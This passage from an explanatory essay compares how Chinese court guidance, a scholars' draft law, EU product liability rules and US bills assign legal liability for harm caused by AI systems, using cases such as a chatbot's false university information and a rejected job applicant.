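On 7 September 2026 China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued general guidance for disputes involving AI, the *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). These Opinions, which have 24 articles, are a judicial policy document and create no new law, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, but they carry considerable authority with lower courts.

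Article 3 makes fault liability the general rule. Strict liability or presumed fault, where defendants must prove that they were not at fault, applies only if a law expressly provides for it. The Personal Information Protection Law does so for some misuse of personal data, which might help the rejected job applicant if her case came under it. The reason for the general rule is to spare a young industry excessive liability, according to People's Daily's report on the Opinions (2026). To decide whether someone was at fault, and how seriously, judges should weigh:

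- the setting in which the AI operates, its autonomy, its transparency, and its potential risks and their reach;
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how well users could foresee and control the harm they might cause.

The Supreme People's Court did not explain whether each factor counts for or against a finding of fault. For example, a developer could argue that a highly autonomous system was beyond its control, and a victim could reply that anyone who releases such a system should take more care. Both arguments fit Article 3. Fang (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, welcomes the Opinions but finds the standard for fault still hard to apply.

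Article 3 refers to developers, providers and users, and gives AI no responsibility of its own. Zhao summarises this in the heading "AI does not bear responsibility", a phrase the court did not use. The judges had little need to state this, because the Civil Code recognises only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations as civil subjects.

The link between control and responsibility is most explicit for copyright. Liu Yan (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that the presiding judge, Li Jian, said nobody escapes liability just because AI generated the work, and that responsibility must match a party's control and duty of care. The Opinions also make infringement easier to prove. A copyright owner has to produce initial evidence, such as substantial similarity between the works. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data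 and how the model works.

Article 7 takes a more cautious approach to harm to someone's reputation or privacy. A provider is liable if the victim notifies it and it does not take timely action, such as stopping the system from generating the content. A user who maliciously prompts a system to produce harmful content is also liable. But providers cannot always wait for a complaint. Jiang (2026), in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, reports that the court's adjudication committee did not want companies to profit without taking responsibility. Where an infringement is obvious, judges may apply an existing rule that makes a provider jointly liable with the user if it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing.

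*规则转译* (Sun, 2026) explains that physical products such as self-driving cars fall under product liability because they can injure people directly. For such products, warnings may protect a company less than they did in Hangzhou. *Product Liability and Safety* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes an earlier case in which an electric car's automatic emergency braking did not perform as advertised. The manual stated that the system could not replace the driver, but the court still found that it fell short of the safety a consumer could reasonably expect.

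Accidents involving driver-assistance systems again raise the problem of many hands, which Chinese law addresses through proportionate liability. The Tsinghua law professor Shen Weixing (2026) explains in *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* that under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, the driver, manufacturer and seller each pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if a court cannot determine the shares. The committee's texts do not include such a rule.

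There is no evidence that the committee directly influenced the Opinions. The Supreme People's Court names eight laws as the basis for the Opinions and does not mention the Norms. Jiang reports that the drafters studied policy documents on AI, but does not say which ones.

### The scholars' draft and the missing AI law

In March 2024, a group of legal scholars and an engineer proposed a fuller set of rules. Under Article 7 of their draft (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*), developers, providers and users all "bear the corresponding legal liabilities" for what they do with AI. Article 7 does not specify who owes what, but later articles do.

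An ordinary provider is liable if it has failed to meet its obligations under the law, and a user is liable if at fault. For "critical AI", a category subject to special supervision, the provider must prove that it was not at fault. A provider that ignores a victim's notice is jointly and severally liable with the user for the additional harm. The provider of a foundation model, a general model on which others build, is also jointly and severally liable if it knows or should know that they are using the model illegally and does nothing, unless the model is open-source.

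This draft would help the rejected job applicant. If hiring tools counted as critical AI, the vendor would have to prove that it had taken proper care. Under Article 35, she could also demand an explanation, refuse a decision made by AI alone and ask for a new one with human participation. The right to a new decision would add to existing law on personal information, which already includes rights to an explanation and to refuse purely automated decisions that strongly affect a person.

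The draft is a proposal by scholars and has no official standing. China still had no dedicated AI law in September 2026, as the Supreme People's Court noted when it issued its Opinions. The state has committed to studying and drafting one, according to *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century. The current five-year plan also includes the narrower task of exploring rules for determining the rights and responsibilities of those who develop, operate and use AI.

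## How analysts compare the committee's approach with ethics and liability rules elsewhere

Analysts began comparing the Governance Principles with foreign documents within two weeks of publication, but nearly always with other ethics guidelines. Few have compared the committee's texts with liability law, so most conclusions about compensation have to come from reading those texts alongside foreign statutes and bills.

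### Shared responsibility as a Confucian ideal

Most of the ideas in the sixth Governance Principle also appear in AI principles written elsewhere. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent sets of AI principles, including the committee's. They found accountability in 97% of them and professional responsibility, meaning the duties of people who design and deploy AI, in 78%. These duties include consulting those affected and considering long-term effects. The committee's accountability mechanism fits the accountability theme, and its appeal to self-discipline fits professional responsibility.

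Such counts may exaggerate how far the drafters agree. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, argue that people from different cultures can accept the same principle but understand it differently. They compared the Governance Principles with the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group advising the European Commission published in April 2019.

Fung and Etienne trace "shared responsibilities" to the Confucian value of harmony, in which people restrain themselves to live well in a community and a capable, virtuous government guides them. On this reading, the committee was showing developers the right direction for the good of society. The European experts drew on the Enlightenment and the memory of totalitarianism, and wanted to protect individuals from specific harms, including abuses by the state. Accordingly, they wrote that the development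 of AI "must be fair", whereas the committee wanted developers to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible".

The European experts also wanted people to be able to contest a decision and obtain redress. The committee gave people a right to know about AI, but no way to challenge what it does to them. The European guidelines would at least address the situation of a job applicant rejected by a CV-screening tool, although they were as voluntary as the committee's principles.

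Fung and Etienne print the two lists side by side in a table, but the rows do not always pair equivalents. Three of the eight are misleading if read across:

| Governance Principle | EU requirement in the same row | Closest EU requirement in content |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance and sharing | Human agency and oversight | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Shared responsibility | Transparency | Accountability |
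| Open collaboration | Accountability | None |

Confucianism may not explain the sixth principle. Fung and Etienne quote its opening sentence, on social responsibility and self-discipline, but do not discuss the next one, in which the committee calls for an accountability mechanism and which has a close European counterpart. "Self-discipline" also has a more ordinary source, since Chinese regulators regularly ask industries to discipline themselves, as regulators do in countries with no Confucian tradition. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, cite the China analyst Graham Webster's observation that the same term in an industry pledge of May 2019 matches broader trends in Chinese digital governance.

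Fung and Etienne also assume that the Chinese public trusts the state and welcomes AI, citing a 2018 survey in which about 70% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI. MERICS cites a 2019 survey in which more than 70% worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. People may trust AI in general and still object to facial recognition, so both results can be true. But the 2019 survey makes it harder to argue that self-discipline is enough because the public has few complaints.

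### Whether the principles led to regulation

Fung and Etienne write that the Chinese principles "are not paths to regulation". *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?*, Fung's shorter version for the World Economic Forum, repeats that the principles are not aimed at regulation.

Binding rules soon followed the Governance Principles. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, and rules on generative AI in August 2023. The generative AI rules give a provider the responsibility of a producer of online content, which is far more definite than anything in the Principles.

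Shen and Liu, in *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*, describe this as a move from soft law to hard law. They class the committee's principles as soft law, which is not binding. It works when companies adopt it voluntarily, write it into contracts or give in to public pressure. Technical standards can go further, because they become binding once a law refers to them. In November 2020 a national standards committee circulated a draft guideline on AI ethics that listed five main risks, including unclear boundaries of responsibility, a problem the expert committee had named in 2019.

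Shen and Liu come closer to discussing liability than the other analysts. They write that accountability for data requires a company to assess the impact of risky processing in advance, keep a record of it and audit itself regularly. A company that breaks these duties can face claims for compensation, administrative penalties and criminal charges. For personal data, legislators had therefore written into law much of what the committee only asked for. Shen and Liu also point out that the Product Quality Law already imposes strict liability on producers for unreasonable risks.

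None of this proves that the principles caused the later rules. In 2017, before the committee existed, the State Council had already planned to introduce ethical norms first and laws later. The internet regulator drafted the rules on algorithms and generative AI and based them on statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Fung and Etienne are therefore right that the principles did not themselves set out a route to regulation, but their phrase would have been wrong within months as a description of China's whole approach.

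Their more careful forecast has been more accurate. They thought China was unlikely to regulate AI "with a broad brush" before people used it widely and it caused serious harm in particular areas, and China has regulated one technology at a time. Shen and Liu expected a comprehensive Chinese law soon after the European Union (EU) passed its AI Act, but the Act passed in 2024 and China still has no such law.

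The EU has meanwhile become more specific about responsibility inside companies. Providers can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code includes a commitment on who manages the most serious risks. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A board committee might oversee the risks, while the head of research owns them and an auditor provides assurance. Providers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The committee wanted to "make clear the responsibilities" of everyone involved in AI, but never broke them down this way. The European list only divides work within a company, however, and does not cover what the company owes to an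 injured person.

### The gap between principle and practice

Daly and colleagues published their report eleven days after the committee released its principles. They found that Chinese AI principles so far lacked legal enforceability and policy implications, "like the AI ethics/governance guidelines elsewhere". Documents of this kind normally lacked penalties in 2019, although critics sometimes treat this as peculiar to China. The European expert group could not fine anyone either.

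MERICS agrees that principles and practice differ everywhere, but finds the gap particularly wide in China, where the state is both regulator and customer. The government buys facial recognition and other surveillance tools, so companies have financial and political reasons not to ask how it uses them. One example is Megvii, which had an executive on the expert committee. It set up an internal ethics committee with a whistleblowing procedure, but one of the listed members says he never joined. MERICS also names Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities.

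This criticism concerns who can be held accountable, as well as the absence of fines. If a company misuses personal data, customers can sue and regulators can intervene. MERICS describes how a visitor won a case against a Hangzhou wildlife park that had introduced facial recognition at its entrance. But people have no comparable remedy when the police use the same technology on them. The committee's Ethical Norms, published after the MERICS report, do address officials but let them set the limits of their own power.

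Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, also see similarities with Western principles but expect different results, with more emphasis on social responsibility and less on individual rights. They do not attempt a full comparison. One of their examples is WeDoctor, a health company that took part in a scheme offering free check-ups to rural residents. The check-up results went to the company's servers without the patients' consent, and WeDoctor used them to train its AI products, including a system that suggests diagnoses to village doctors.

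Roberts and colleagues acknowledge the case for sharing the data. China had about 1.8 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.4 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and better software could help the same villages. They still consider it unethical to override individual rights so easily. The example is better evidence of what "shared" responsibility can mean when patients have no say than of what a company may do now. It is weak evidence of the latter because it predates the Personal Information Protection Law, which generally requires separate consent for the use of health data.

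### Who pays under the EU's product liability directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and extends strict liability to software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Some sources, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, use the original wording, "after 9 December", which the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed to close a one-day gap.

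Member states must write the directive into national law before an injured person can rely on it against a company. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put its bill to do so before parliament.

Under EU law, the manufacturer is liable, and software developers count as manufacturers. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or another company in the supply chain, and in some cases from an online platform. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, whereas Chinese law often limits each company's liability to its own share. EU law exempts developers of free and open-source software if they supply it outside a commercial activity.

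A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. For AI, even this could be too difficult to prove, because the company holds the evidence. The directive therefore allows a court to order disclosure once the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

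In most member states, a manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence might matter for AI systems whose behaviour surprises even their makers. But a developer cannot simply blame a later update because, as Januschewsky explains, a manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software.

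### Whether Liang would have won in Europe

The directive's list of harms is much narrower than its list of defendants. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. Januschewsky adds that claimants no longer have to bear the first 500 euros of property damage. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

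Liang, who sued in Hangzhou over a chatbot's false information about a university, would therefore probably have lost under the directive too. His case would have been stronger in one respect, because the directive would have treated the chatbot as a product even though it runs on the provider's servers, while the Hangzhou court treated it as a service. But his claimed losses were purely economic, and he had not proved them.

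ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as purchases for their users. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

Liang would have faced another obstacle, because the recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that wrong advice in a health column did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed the column and left grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A chatbot provider could argue that a false answer is likewise bad information and not a defect in the software. The counterargument is that a newspaper carries a columnist's words, while a chatbot generates its own, so a tendency to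 invent facts is a flaw in how it works. European courts have yet to settle this.

If a chatbot contributed to a user's death or mental illness, the result could be very different in China and the EU. In China, the provider's duty of care is still uncertain. In the EU, the family would not have to prove that the provider was careless, but would still need to link the death to a defect.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

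The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover many of the remaining harms, but withdrew it in 2025. Liability would still have depended on fault, as it generally does in China, but claimants would have found it easier to prove their case. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output.

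This proposal would have helped the rejected job applicant more than the product liability directive does. The Commission gave discrimination by recruitment software as an example of what the proposal was meant to address. But she would still have needed a national law that made her treatment unlawful, and European discrimination law covers grounds such as sex, ethnicity and disability, not holding a vocational diploma.

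Liang would have gained little. A general chatbot would not usually have counted as high-risk, so he could not have used the disclosure rule. Whether he could claim for purely economic loss would have depended on the country, since French law allows such claims more readily than German law. A presumption about the cause of a loss would not have helped him either, because he could not show that he had suffered one.

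In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing liability rules back. One Green member remarked that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, but strict liability has covered exploding chargers since 1985. Cases like those of Liang and the job applicant are harder because neither was physically hurt.

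### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI. Victims mostly rely on state law, which lets them sue for negligence or for a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. European rules make a similar distinction between software and information.

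Members of Congress have proposed very different changes. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and, even without proof of carelessness, unreasonably dangerous defects. The bill covers financial and reputational injury, so it would suit Liang better than the EU directive, but he would still have to prove that the chatbot had harmed him.

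The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, focuses on developers of the most advanced models. It would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A third party is usually someone other than the developer and the user. That would exclude Liang, who was using the chatbot himself, but could include people who have no dealings with the developer. In 2019 the committee briefly included such people as "recipients", though it offered them information, not compensation. Congress has not passed the draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

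Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would instead shift responsibility from AI developers to the professionals who use their tools. If a doctor or lawyer made a mistake while using an AI tool, its developer would be immune from civil claims, provided it had published enough about how the tool works and where it fails. The professional would still owe patients or clients the usual duty of care. In the committee's terms, the developer's duty would largely end with telling the user about the system's limits, and the user would be liable for what went wrong afterwards.
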